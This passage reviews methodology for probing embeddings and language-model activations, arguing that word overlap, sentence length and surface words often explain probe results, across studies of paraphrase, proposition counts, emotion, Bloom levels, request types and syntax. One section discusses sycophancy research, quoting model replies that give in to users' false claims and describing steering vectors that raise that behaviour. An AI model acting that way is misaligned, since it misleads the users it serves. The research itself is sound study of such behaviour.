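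Benchmark scores also suggest that embedding models are sensitive to wording. *PTEB* (2025) used language models to paraphrase the texts of existing benchmarks, and the embedding models' average score fell on 18 of 20 multilingual datasets. Small changes in meaning during paraphrasing could explain part of the drop.

A more serious limitation is that the triplet test sets wording against meaning. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) measured the effect of this with nine encoder configurations and two tasks. When the opposites shared most of their words with the anchor and the faithful rewrites shared few, cosine gave an AUC of exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 comparisons, meaning that every opposite was closer to its anchor than any faithful rewrite was.

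Frias then compared texts with the same amount of overlap, and the AUC rose to between 0.44 and 0.815. When complete reversals were compared directly with paraphrases, both with high overlap, the two strongest encoders scored between 0.79 and 0.90. These figures are imprecise because there were only ten pairs of each kind, but the best encoders clearly responded to meaning once overlap no longer favoured the wrong answer. A failed triplet therefore shows that shared words affect the embedding more than the change in meaning does. As with the cosines in Denning and colleagues' study, a probe might still detect that change.

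### Embeddings of reversed and shuffled text

Triplets test cases where reordering the words changes the meaning. Another way to measure the role of word order is to scramble the text and see how well its embedding still works. In *ReverseEOL*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 2 7B. They gave the model a sentence with a prompt asking for the sentence's meaning in one word, and used the last token's vector as the embedding. They then repeated this with the words in reverse order, as in "cat a chasing is dog little The", and in random order.

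The table gives average scores on seven sentence-similarity datasets (STS) and on 32 MTEB datasets. For the last two rows, Lin and colleagues averaged two embeddings of each text.

| Word order | STS | MTEB |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.9 | 44.6 |
| Reversed | 71.3 | 44.5 |
| Shuffled | 65.7 | 43.3 |
| Original and reversed, averaged | 78.7 | 49.9 |
| Original and shuffled, averaged | 76.7 | 48.2 |

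Shuffling the words lowered scores by 9.2 points on STS but only 1.3 on MTEB, and two other prompts gave similar results. The small drop on MTEB is consistent with the strong MTEB scores of averaged static vectors. Llama 2 may still have used word order, because it may have inferred a plausible order from the shuffled words, as GPT-2 did in the iterative-shuffling study.

Scrambling the word order changed the embeddings considerably but hardly lowered their MTEB scores. Lin and colleagues compared the embeddings using CKA, which measures how similarly two sets of embeddings arrange the same texts, with 1 meaning the same arrangement. Changing the prompt while keeping the original word order gave values above 0.9, while comparing the original and scrambled versions gave only 0.67 to 0.71.

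Averaging the embeddings of the original and reversed text improved both scores. Lin and colleagues attribute this to causal attention, because reversing the text lets each word's vector draw on the words that originally came after it. They point out that reversal helps more than shuffling because it preserves some sequential structure.

Another possible reason is that averaging cancels some of what is specific to each word order and leaves more of what the two versions share, including their words. This would explain why even a shuffled copy adds 3.6 points on MTEB, but not why reversal helps more than shuffling. If it is right, the averaged embeddings could do worse than the originals on captions with swapped objects, but Lin and colleagues did not test those captions separately.

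## Sentence length as a rival explanation for proposition counts (Li and colleagues, November 2026)

Sentence length can confound a test of meaning in current embedding models, just as word overlap can. Longer sentences usually state more facts, so a probe that seems to count the facts in a sentence may only be estimating its length. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (Li, Wu and Cui, 2026) tests whether linear probes do more than that. Sentence length alone predicted the number of facts better than two of the three probes did. But when two sentences had the same length, the probes identified the one with more facts about 70% of the time. The probes therefore detect something besides length, though it may be only particular words and punctuation marks.

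Search and fact-checking systems often use a language model to split sentences into separate facts, or propositions, but models differ widely in how finely they split. An estimate of how many propositions a sentence should yield would help catch bad splits.

### Counting propositions

The human counts come from the dataset in *PropSegmEnt* (Chen, Buthpitiya and colleagues, 2022). Three trained raters marked the propositions in each sentence. A proposition is a distinct fact that a reader learns directly from the sentence. "The 82nd NFL Draft took place from April 27-29, 2017 in Philadelphia" has two, one about the date and one about the place. A sentence that lists five of an actress's films, each with its year in brackets, has ten.

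Raters often disagreed about where one proposition ends and another begins. Their agreement, measured by F1 score, was only 0.57 out of 1, even though Chen and colleagues treated two propositions as the same if they shared 80% of their tokens. The reference for each sentence is the version by the rater whose propositions the other two matched most often. Raters who mark more propositions have more chances of a match, so the reference counts are probably somewhat high.

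Li and colleagues used the Wikipedia part of the dataset, which they report as 6,093 sentences with an average of 4.18 propositions. They trained on 5,062 sentences, kept 382 for development and tested on 539, for a total of 5,983. The reported figure probably includes the sentences they dropped as uninformative or unclear, because there were 110 of those, which is exactly the difference.

Li and colleagues compared three encoders. MiniLM, from 2021, has 22 million parameters and produces mean-pooled embeddings of 384 numbers. The other two are versions of Qwen3-Embedding with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that these models use last-token pooling, with a special token at the end of the text, and produce embeddings of 1,024 or 2,560 numbers. Li and colleagues describe MiniLM as older than contrastive training, which teaches an encoder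 to place related texts close together. But the model's documentation (Hugging Face, *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*) describes contrastive training on a billion sentence pairs, so the three encoders differ less than that description suggests.

The probe is a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Li and colleagues chose the penalty's strength using only the training sentences. They also scaled every embedding to norm 1, which preserves any information about sentence length in the embedding's direction.

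### Three measures of success

The simplest baseline is the number of tokens (roughly words and punctuation marks). Li and colleagues also tried two rule-based counters. The first is their own version of CPIDR, a program from *Automatic measurement of propositional idea density from part-of-speech tagging* (Brown, Snodgrass and colleagues, 2008). CPIDR mainly counts verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and conjunctions. The second counter counts verbs with a tense and nouns that describe events.

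| Predictor | Rank correlation with reference count | After removing length | Equal-length pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM probe | 0.827 | 0.490 | 69.8% |
| Qwen3 0.6B probe | 0.768 | 0.399 | 66.9% |
| Qwen3 4B probe | 0.789 | 0.455 | 71.0% |
| Token count | 0.810 | −0.042 | Undefined |
| CPIDR | 0.659 | −0.179 | 41.6% |
| Verb and event counter | 0.570 | −0.064 | 48.3% |

From the first column alone, the Qwen3 probes would seem to add nothing to the token count. The second column uses partial correlation, which measures whether two quantities still vary together after accounting for a third.

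| Tokens | Propositions | Probe's prediction | Propositions minus average for that length | Prediction minus average for that length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 10 | 3 | 5 | +1 | +1 |
| 30 | 5 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 30 | 7 | 5 | +1 | 0 |

The token count has a correlation of 0.89 with the number of propositions, and the probe's prediction has a correlation of only 0.77 with it. But the probe distinguishes the two short sentences, which the token count can't do. The partial correlation is 0.71, the ordinary correlation between the last two columns. With more than two lengths, one replaces the subtracted averages with the values that a regression on length predicts.

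The same result follows from the three ordinary correlations. Writing *n* for the number of propositions, *p* for the prediction and *l* for length,

(*r*ₙₚ − *r*ₙₗ*r*ₚₗ) / √((1 − *r*ₙₗ²)(1 − *r*ₚₗ²)) = (0.775 − 0.894 × 0.577) / √(0.2 × 0.667) = 0.71

Token count has no partial correlation in this sense, because subtracting the values it predicts for itself leaves only zeros. The published −0.042 must be an artefact of the calculation. Token count adds nothing beyond length by definition, so this is not an empirical finding.

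Li and colleagues did the calculation on ranks. In their test set, length accounts for about 66% of the variance in the ranked counts (0.810 squared). The probes account for 16% to 24% of the rest, or about 5% to 8% of the total. This is similar to conditional probing with length as the baseline, except that the probes did not receive length as an input. Probes trained with length as an additional input might extract more.

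Regression removes only the linear part of the relation. The third measure avoids this limitation by comparing sentences with the same number of tokens but different reference counts. The test set has 2,341 such pairs, and guessing would order half of them correctly. The published confidence intervals of about ±2 points are too narrow because they treat the pairs as independent, although the average sentence appears in almost nine of them. But even 270 pairs with no sentences in common would give a standard error of only 3 points, so scores of 67% to 71% are very unlikely to be due to chance.

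Li and colleagues also conclude that the probes match human agreement, since two annotators' counts correlate at 0.735. This comparison is weak because the token count's correlation also exceeds 0.735. A probe's correlation can also be higher than the correlation between annotators. If two annotators make independent errors of similar size around the same true count, a perfect predictor of that count would correlate with either annotator's counts at √0.735, or 0.86.

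### A pilot study that predicted its own labels

Before this study, Li and colleagues ran a pilot on 48 sentences and later retracted its regression results. The table compares the partial correlations.

| Probe | Pilot | Main study |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, whitened | 0.58 | 0.36 |

The pilot suggested that only the newer encoder represents the number of propositions, and that extracting this number requires whitening, which transforms the vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The main study reversed both findings. Whitening made almost no difference to MiniLM and lowered the 4B model's partial correlation by 0.11.

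The pilot trained on 47 sentences at a time and tested on the one left out, but it calculated the whitening from all 48. Li and colleagues explain that with so few sentences and so many dimensions, the prediction for the left-out sentence approached its true label. An idealised case shows how this can happen. Whitening subtracts the mean, so the 48 vectors **v**₁ to **v**₄₈ sum to zero, and the last one equals minus the sum of the others. Suppose that someone also subtracts the mean of all 48 counts, so that the results, *y*₁ to *y*₄₈, sum to zero too. With hundreds of dimensions, a linear probe *f* with no constant term can fit the 47 training counts exactly. Then

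*f*(**v**₄₈) = −*f*(**v**₁) − … − *f*(**v**₄₇) = −*y*₁ − … − *y*₄₇ = *y*₄₈

With any encoder, the probe gives the correct count for a sentence it never trained on. A perfect score would have looked suspicious, but the pilot's raw correlations were 0.46 for MiniLM and 0.87 for Qwen3, which looked like an ordinary gap between a weak and a strong encoder. Shuffling the counts among the sentences would have been a good test, because the algebra works equally well for meaningless labels.

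A similar problem may affect another result. Li and colleagues argue that embeddings can't be used to tell whether a proposition belongs to a sentence. A model trained to judge entailment did this task with 92.8% accuracy. In a test on 48 sentences, the cosine similarity between a sentence and a proposition was 0.68 to 0.71 whether or not the proposition belonged. They also tried to rebuild each sentence's embedding as a weighted sum of its propositions' embeddings, and report that the sum failed to account for 94% of the embedding for MiniLM and 99.99% for Qwen3.

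These figures can't describe the same vectors. If a sentence vector has a cosine of 0.7 with even one of its proposition vectors, the residual after projecting onto the propositions can be at most √(1 − 0.7²), or 0.71, of the sentence vector's length. The larger figures may come from whitened vectors, which are almost orthogonal in a small sample regardless of their content.

### Errors on long sentences

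The probes predicted too few propositions for long sentences. For the longest tenth of the test sentences (48 to 98 tokens), the average prediction was too low by 1.5 propositions for MiniLM, 1.9 for Qwen3 0.6B and 2.3 for Qwen3 4B. For sentences with eleven or more propositions, the average predictions were only 9.1 to 9.5.

The second pattern is partly inevitable, because any imperfect regression predicts values closer to the average than the most extreme true ones. The error that depends on length is more informative, since a probe with accurate access to length could have corrected it. Long sentences may be harder to tell apart by their embeddings than short ones, because each added word changes the direction of an average less. That explanation suits MiniLM, which averages, better than the Qwen3 models, which don't.

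The MiniLM probe's advantage over the token count was also largest for long sentences. Among the 136 sentences with at least 36 tokens, its predictions correlated with the reference counts at 0.724, compared with 0.456 for the token count. Among shorter sentences with no numbers, quantifiers, negation or modal verbs, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.747 and 0.741. Selecting sentences by length is bound to weaken length as a predictor, but the probe evidently used information other than length.

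### Cues other than length

Besides sentence length, a few words and punctuation marks could help predict how many facts a sentence states. "The lawyer, the author and the student danced" states three facts, one about each dancer. "The lawyer danced with the student all night long" has the same number of tokens, counting the comma and the final full stops, but states fewer facts. A predictor based only on commas and "and" would correctly rank the first sentence higher. Using these cues is not a mistake, since they help English speakers express several facts in one sentence, but it doesn't require composition.

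An earlier probing task shows that controlling for length does not remove such cues. Conneau and colleagues sampled sentences so that parse-tree depth would not correlate with length, but averaged word vectors still scored about twice the majority-class baseline.

Li and colleagues conclude that CPIDR and the verb and event counter only measure length, but their results for CPIDR contradict this. CPIDR ordered only 41.6% of the equal-length pairs correctly, which is clearly below chance, so reversing its answers would give about 58%. The kinds of words in a sentence therefore carry information about the number of propositions beyond what length provides. CPIDR may do worse than chance because a sentence with more verbs, adjectives and prepositions has less room for lists of names, which can produce many propositions.

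CPIDR was also at a disadvantage because its rules follow an older definition of a proposition. By that definition, "The old gray mare has a very large nose" contains five propositions, since every adjective adds one. Brown and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.97 between CPIDR's counts and human counts for 80 speech samples. But each sample consisted of ten sentences of any length, so sentence length could explain much of that agreement too.

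The token count may be the wrong measure of length. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show that controlling for an imperfect measure of a confound can make another variable seem to add information when it does not, especially in large samples. Encoders split unusual names into several pieces, so two sentences with equal token counts in PropSegmEnt can differ in length for Qwen3. If sentences with many names also tend to have more propositions, the probe could still benefit from length. Matching the pairs on each encoder's own token count would test this.

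The larger gap is that none of the baselines were trained on the 5,062 training sentences, whereas the probes used them to fit hundreds or thousands of weights. A fairer baseline would be a ridge regression trained on the same sentences, with length and the counts of individual words, punctuation marks and verb forms as inputs. The small advantage of large models is consistent with such a simple explanation. MiniLM did about as well as a model with 4 billion parameters, and the larger model still ordered 68.7% of the pairs correctly when Li and colleagues cut its embedding from 2,560 numbers to 256. If the regression also reached about 70%, the probes' accuracy would not be evidence that embeddings represent propositions. If it stayed near CPIDR's 58%, something else would have to explain most of the probes' advantage on equal-length pairs.

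## Word-count baselines for probes on language-model activations (2025 and 2026)

Researchers who probe the hidden states of chat models often also train a classifier on the words, a baseline that the proposition study lacked. They need this baseline because they make larger claims, such as that a linear classifier can detect when a model is giving in to its user, when a conversation has high stakes, or how much thinking a question requires.

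In recent studies, word-count baselines score anywhere from 0.01 AUC below the activation probe to far below it. The gap depends partly on the task and partly on how researchers build the baseline.

### TF-IDF and the standard comparison

The usual baseline is TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which gives each word in a text the weight

count in the text × log₂(*N* / number of texts that contain the word)

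where *N* is the number of texts in the collection. Suppose the collection has just two replies, "You are right about the Nile" and "You are wrong about the Nile". Five words occur in both replies, so their weight is log₂(2/2), or 0. "Right" and "wrong" occur in one reply each, so their weight is log₂(2/1), or 1. Common software uses a variant of the formula that leaves frequent words a small weight.

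A classifier trained on these weights can learn that "right" suggests a model has given in. But it can't distinguish "You are right and I was wrong" from "I was right and you are wrong", because they contain the same words. Some versions also count pairs of neighbouring words, and these could separate the two sentences because only the first contains "are right".

In the standard comparison, researchers train one classifier on TF-IDF weights and another on hidden states, using the same labels, and test both on new texts. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) did this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) probed for the emotion in short descriptions of personal experiences, and *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation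 Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) looked for conversations that could lead to serious harm.

Two other studies classify questions or requests by what they demand. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (Raimondi and Gabbrielli, 2026) uses the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scale that runs from remembering facts to creating something new. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests into eight classes by what an AI agent would have to do to fulfil them.

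| Study | Property | Model | Chance | TF-IDF | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baez and colleagues | Sycophancy about facts (AUC) | Gemma 3 12B | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Baez and colleagues | Sycophancy about opinions (AUC) | Gemma 3 12B | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Baez and colleagues | Sycophancy about facts (AUC) | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Baez and colleagues | Sycophancy about opinions (AUC) | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
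| McKenzie and colleagues | High stakes (AUC) | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.5 | Far lower | 0.92 |
| Bollepally and colleagues | Ten emotions (accuracy) | Llama 3.2 3B | 10% | 54.6% | 63.6% |
| Raimondi and Gabbrielli | Six Bloom levels (accuracy) | Four models | 16.7% | 73% | About 90% |
| Choo and colleagues | Eight classes of request (accuracy) | Llama 3.1 8B | 12.5% | 83.3% | 94.0% |

### Near-ties on sycophancy

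Baez and colleagues used a language model to write conversations in which a user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion and the assistant disagrees. The user then pushes back with a phrase such as "That's plain wrong." Gemma or Llama wrote the next reply, and GPT-5 labelled that reply sycophantic if it accepted the false claim or endorsed the opinion.

The probe used the hidden state at the end of this reply, after the model had already given in or held firm. One sycophantic reply from Gemma begins "You are absolutely right to challenge me! My apologies." One that holds firm begins "Okay, I understand you disagree." Another model had cut each reply just after the passage that revealed the assistant's position, which removed irrelevant text but left mostly the phrases that a word-count baseline can use.

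Each test set had about 100 replies, so a single AUC of 0.97 has a standard error of nearly 0.02. Baez and colleagues averaged over five random splits, which reduces the error, but Gemma's lead of 0.01 on facts is still too small to interpret. Llama's lead of 0.08 on opinions is more convincing.

Baez and colleagues conclude that the Gemma probe may rely partly on surface features. The probe's tie with the word-count baseline is consistent with that but doesn't prove it, because two classifiers can reach the same score from different information. For example, the hidden state could encode that the model has given in, and the words could also indicate this. The tie means only that the probe's score is no evidence of information beyond the words. Conditional probing with the word counts as the baseline would be a stricter comparison.

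Baez and colleagues also changed the models' behaviour by adding a vector to the hidden states, equal to the average difference between the hidden states for sycophantic and other replies. This moved the rate of sycophancy by up to 68 percentage points for facts and 80 for opinions in Gemma, and by 22 and 59 points in Llama. The intervention had a larger effect in Gemma, whose probe had the smaller lead over word counts. These results don't settle what the vector represents, because a vector that only made "You're right" a more likely opening would also produce sycophantic replies.

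The study's main finding should also be checked against a word baseline. In Gemma, a probe trained on sycophancy about facts scored 0.91 on sycophancy about opinions, and one trained on opinions scored 0.87 on facts. In Llama, the scores were 0.61 and 0.70. Baez and colleagues infer that Gemma represents the two kinds of sycophancy similarly and Llama represents them differently. But Gemma may just use the same stock phrases for both. One of its sycophantic replies about an opinion begins "You're right to push back", much like the reply about a fact. Training a TF-IDF classifier on one kind of sycophancy and testing it on the other would show how much of the pattern comes from phrasing. The published TF-IDF scores cover only training and testing on the same kind.

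### Pretrained word vectors as a fairer baseline

McKenzie and colleagues found a much larger gap, with the probe far outperforming the best word-count classifier. They trained their classifiers on about 8,000 texts written by GPT-4o and tested them on six datasets from other sources, including medical reports, social media posts and conversations involving software tools.

The bag-of-words classifier did much better on the training data, where it reached 88.9% accuracy. Words such as "crisis" and "emergency" predicted high stakes, while "minor", "delightful" and "whiskers" predicted low stakes. "Whiskers" probably reflects the many texts about pets, and it is little help in judging the stakes of a medical report.

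The gap on new datasets may therefore come from how the two classifiers learn about words. A TF-IDF classifier has no weight for a word that never occurred in its training texts, so it ignores "haemorrhage" if the word is missing from them. A language model has already learned from its own training that "haemorrhage" resembles "bleeding", and a probe can benefit from that similarity without any understanding of the situation as a whole.

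A fairer baseline is a probe on the average of the token vectors in the model's input layer, the same context-free vectors that Bondielli and colleagues used. These vectors reflect what the model learned about individual words, but not how the words combine in a particular text. McKenzie and colleagues compared their probe with prompted and fine-tuned language models, but not with a probe on this average.

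Bollepally and colleagues compared their probes with a TF-IDF baseline. They took 400 descriptions for each of ten emotions, averaged the token vectors at every layer of Llama 3.2 3B and trained a linear probe on each layer. The input-layer probe reached 54.5% accuracy, almost the same as TF-IDF at 54.6%, while the layer 11 probe reached 63.6%. With 800 test descriptions, each accuracy has a standard error of a little under 2 points, so the improvement at layer 11 is unlikely to be due to chance.

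With 3,200 training descriptions, TF-IDF did not seem to be hurt by starting with no knowledge of words. The additional 9 points came from processing in the layers above. Some of that processing may not depend on word order, because a middle layer can respond to a combination of words wherever they occur, while a linear classifier on an average can only add up their separate effects. Shuffling the words in each description, as Adi and colleagues did with sentences, would show how much of the gain depends on the original order.

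The probe's lead over TF-IDF also depended on which emotions were being compared. In telling "furious" from "grateful", the probe scored 98.0% and TF-IDF 87.5%. In telling "afraid" from "terrified", they scored 60.3% and 61.4%. This near-tie may be due more to the labels than to either classifier. One description labelled "terrified" mentions only that a tornado came through the writer's area the previous week, and another writer might have chosen "afraid" for the same event.

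### Cues that word counts leave out

Raimondi and Gabbrielli expected words to predict Bloom levels. For example, questions that test memory tend to use "define" or "list", while those that ask for evaluation use "justify". TF-IDF reached 73% accuracy on their 1,128 questions, and sentence embeddings reached 62%. Embeddings may mainly capture a question's topic, which matters less here than its verb, and this would explain their lower score.

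The probes reached about 90%, 17 points above the TF-IDF baseline, which shows that they use something other than the separate words. Raimondi and Gabbrielli conclude that the models represent more than surface wording, but the probes could be using another surface cue. Standard TF-IDF software discards punctuation, capitalization and word order. The probes used the final token's hidden state, so a final question mark or full stop could help them separate questions from instructions.

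Two results make such cues plausible. The probes passed 90% at the second of 36 layers in Qwen3 4B and the fourth of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, where the networks had used few layers to build a complex representation. The probes also often confused "Apply" with "Create", although these levels are far apart on the scale. Raimondi and Gabbrielli suggest that this happens because questions at both levels are often phrased as instructions.

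The questions came from two sources, students' queries and educational multiple-choice questions. Raimondi and Gabbrielli describe balancing the number of questions at each level, but not the mix of sources within each level. If most of the questions at some levels came from one source, a probe could gain accuracy by recognising that source's style.

Their check for sentence length is also weaker than it looks. They found no significant difference in length between the levels, but the *p*-value was 0.053, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A classifier given only the number of words would have directly measured how much length could help tell the levels apart.

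### Tracing a probe's score to words

A probe can beat the word-count baseline and still depend on particular words. McKenzie and colleagues wrote test messages by hand to look for such failures. In one message, someone collects a food delivery through emergency exit doors and asks whether this was wrong. The probe classified the message as high-stakes, but no longer did so when they deleted "emergency". They also found that phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered the probe's score even when the situation was serious. "Emergency" and "minor" were also among the most predictive words for the bag-of-words classifier.

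In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) looked for this dependence systematically. Their probes identify the relation between two things in a text, such as a bridge and the river it crosses. The probes read the outputs of attention heads, each of which is a weighted sum over the tokens so far. A linear probe also computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so one can divide its score exactly among the tokens.

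They compared each token's contribution with a TF-IDF measure of how typical that token was of the predicted relation. Across four models, the average rank correlation was only 0.10 to 0.12, and about half of the positive contributions came from words typical of the relation. They counted a wrong prediction as fitting a word shortcut if the correlation was at least 0.30 and at least half of the positive contributions came from typical words. Only 5.3% to 7.7% of the wrong predictions met both conditions.

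These results suggest that telltale words are not the main cause of the probes' mistakes. The results are less informative about correct predictions, which could also depend on such words. The TF-IDF measure is noisy because it used only five example texts for each relation. The model may also have mixed information from earlier tokens into a token's vector, so a high contribution from "river" may not come from that word alone.

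### Queries with misleading wording

Choo and colleagues designed a more direct test, in which the wording of a query suggests the wrong answer. They trained three probes on 1,600 ordinary queries, each to predict one property:

- Source: whether the answer requires information from outside the query and the model's own knowledge.
- Transformation: whether the task requires calculation, comparison or other processing.
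- World effect: whether the request would change something, as a booking or a deletion does.

GPT-5 then wrote queries with a misleading cue for one of these properties. In one query, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, and the user asks how many cables it lists. The query already contains the answer, but the title suggests that an agent should look up live inventory data.

Claude Sonnet 5 labelled the candidates without seeing the intended answers and checked that each was natural and unambiguous and contained an identifiable misleading cue. The 220 queries that passed became the test set. Choo and colleagues fixed this set before testing any classifier, so they could not select queries that favoured the probes.

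The table shows accuracy on the property each query's wording targets. The bag-of-words baseline uses words and word pairs, and the n-gram baseline adds short strings of letters. E5 is a sentence embedding model, and the probe uses Llama 3.1 8B.

| Property | Queries | Bag of words | N-gram | E5 | Probe | Probe on ordinary queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 77 | 61.0% | 64.9% | 55.8% | 72.7% | 97.3% |
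| Transformation | 70 | 44.3% | 44.3% | 55.7% | 67.1% | 97.3% |
| World effect | 73 | 79.5% | 76.7% | 75.3% | 97.3% | 99.2% |

The probe leads the bag of words by 11.7 points on source, 22.9 on transformation and 17.8 on world effect. Over the whole set, it classified 174 queries correctly, compared with 137 for the n-gram and E5 baselines, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence is weaker for some individual properties. On source, the probe's lead over the n-gram baseline comes from only six queries. Beating E5 is also a modest achievement, because shared words often mislead embedding models.

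The probe's own error rate rose from under 3% to 27% on source and 33% on transformation. Much of its accuracy on ordinary queries therefore depended on information that usually agrees with the wording. It made only two mistakes on world effect, but Choo and colleagues labelled that property according to the verbs in the query, so "find a hotel" counts as changing nothing even if the user plans to book one. The probe had to recognise which verbs expressed the request, which takes more than counting words but doesn't require working out an action's consequences.

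The choice of layer may have contributed to these losses. Choo and colleagues chose each probe's layer by its accuracy on 160 ordinary queries, where the wording and the correct answer usually agree. For transformation, they chose layer 7 of 32, where the probe answered 159 queries correctly, but the probes at layers 16 to 18 each answered 157 correctly. A difference of two queries is weak evidence about which layer would give the best accuracy on misleadingly worded queries. The nearly perfect world-effect probe used layer 16, so a deeper layer might also have helped with transformation.

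The baselines' scores suggest that some queries didn't mislead a word-count classifier. A classifier that followed the false cue every time would get every query wrong, but the bag-of-words baseline scored 79.5% on world effect. Claude judged whether a cue was misleading, and its judgement may not match the weights that a classifier learned from 1,600 examples. A stricter test would include only queries that a separately trained word-count classifier gets wrong.

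Word counts also change the interpretation of the paper's other main result. On ordinary queries, probes on four models identified all three properties together in 92.5% to 94.8% of cases. When Choo and colleagues gave the same models four examples and asked them to name the properties, the models succeeded in only 54.3% to 69.5%. The title, *Structured but Silent*, refers to this gap. But a bag-of-words classifier with no access to hidden states scored 83.3%, also well above the models' own answers. Much of the gap may therefore come from training on 1,600 labelled queries instead of seeing four.

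### Distance between words in syntactic probes

Most of these baselines ignore word order beyond short strings of words, so they can't show whether a probe relies on word positions. This matters for probes meant to recover a sentence's syntax. In "the mouse quickly and silently moves", for example, a syntactic probe should link "mouse" to "moves" although three words separate them.

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, tested how the distance between two words affects structural probes. A structural probe learns a linear map *B* such that, for the vectors *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ of two words,

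‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖² ≈ number of syntactic links on the path between the words

Words with a direct link should therefore be close together. An algorithm then connects all the sentence's words into the tree with the smallest total distance, and the probe predicts a link correctly if that link appears in the tree.

Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the probes on English web text, using hidden states from Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large. Accuracy fell as the distance between linked words grew. To isolate the effect of distance, they inserted adverbs between the subject and the verb of simple sentences, much as Ettinger and colleagues did in their negation task. A distance of three words lowered accuracy on the subject-verb link by about 40 percentage points. The predictability of the words made little difference.

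The noun next to the verb also caused probe errors in sentences such as "the mouse by the cat moves", where that noun is not the subject. When the subject and verb were adjacent inside a nested clause, distances between the original hidden states identified the subject-verb link as well as the trained probes did. Diego-Simón and colleagues attribute this to the words' adjacent positions.

An average score on natural text can hide this weakness, because most syntactic links in English are short. Training on such text also tends to bias a probe towards linking neighbouring words, since this usually reduces its error. The failures on longer links may therefore come from the probe rather than the language model, whose hidden states could still contain those links in a form the probe misses.

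The distance between words doesn't explain all of the probes' success. Overall, the probes identified links far more accurately than the baselines, which included distances between the original hidden states. A related probe that also learns each link's direction and type lost accuracy more slowly as the words got farther apart. To measure syntax separately from position, one can compare linked and unlinked word pairs that are the same distance apart, as Li and colleagues did with sentences of equal length.
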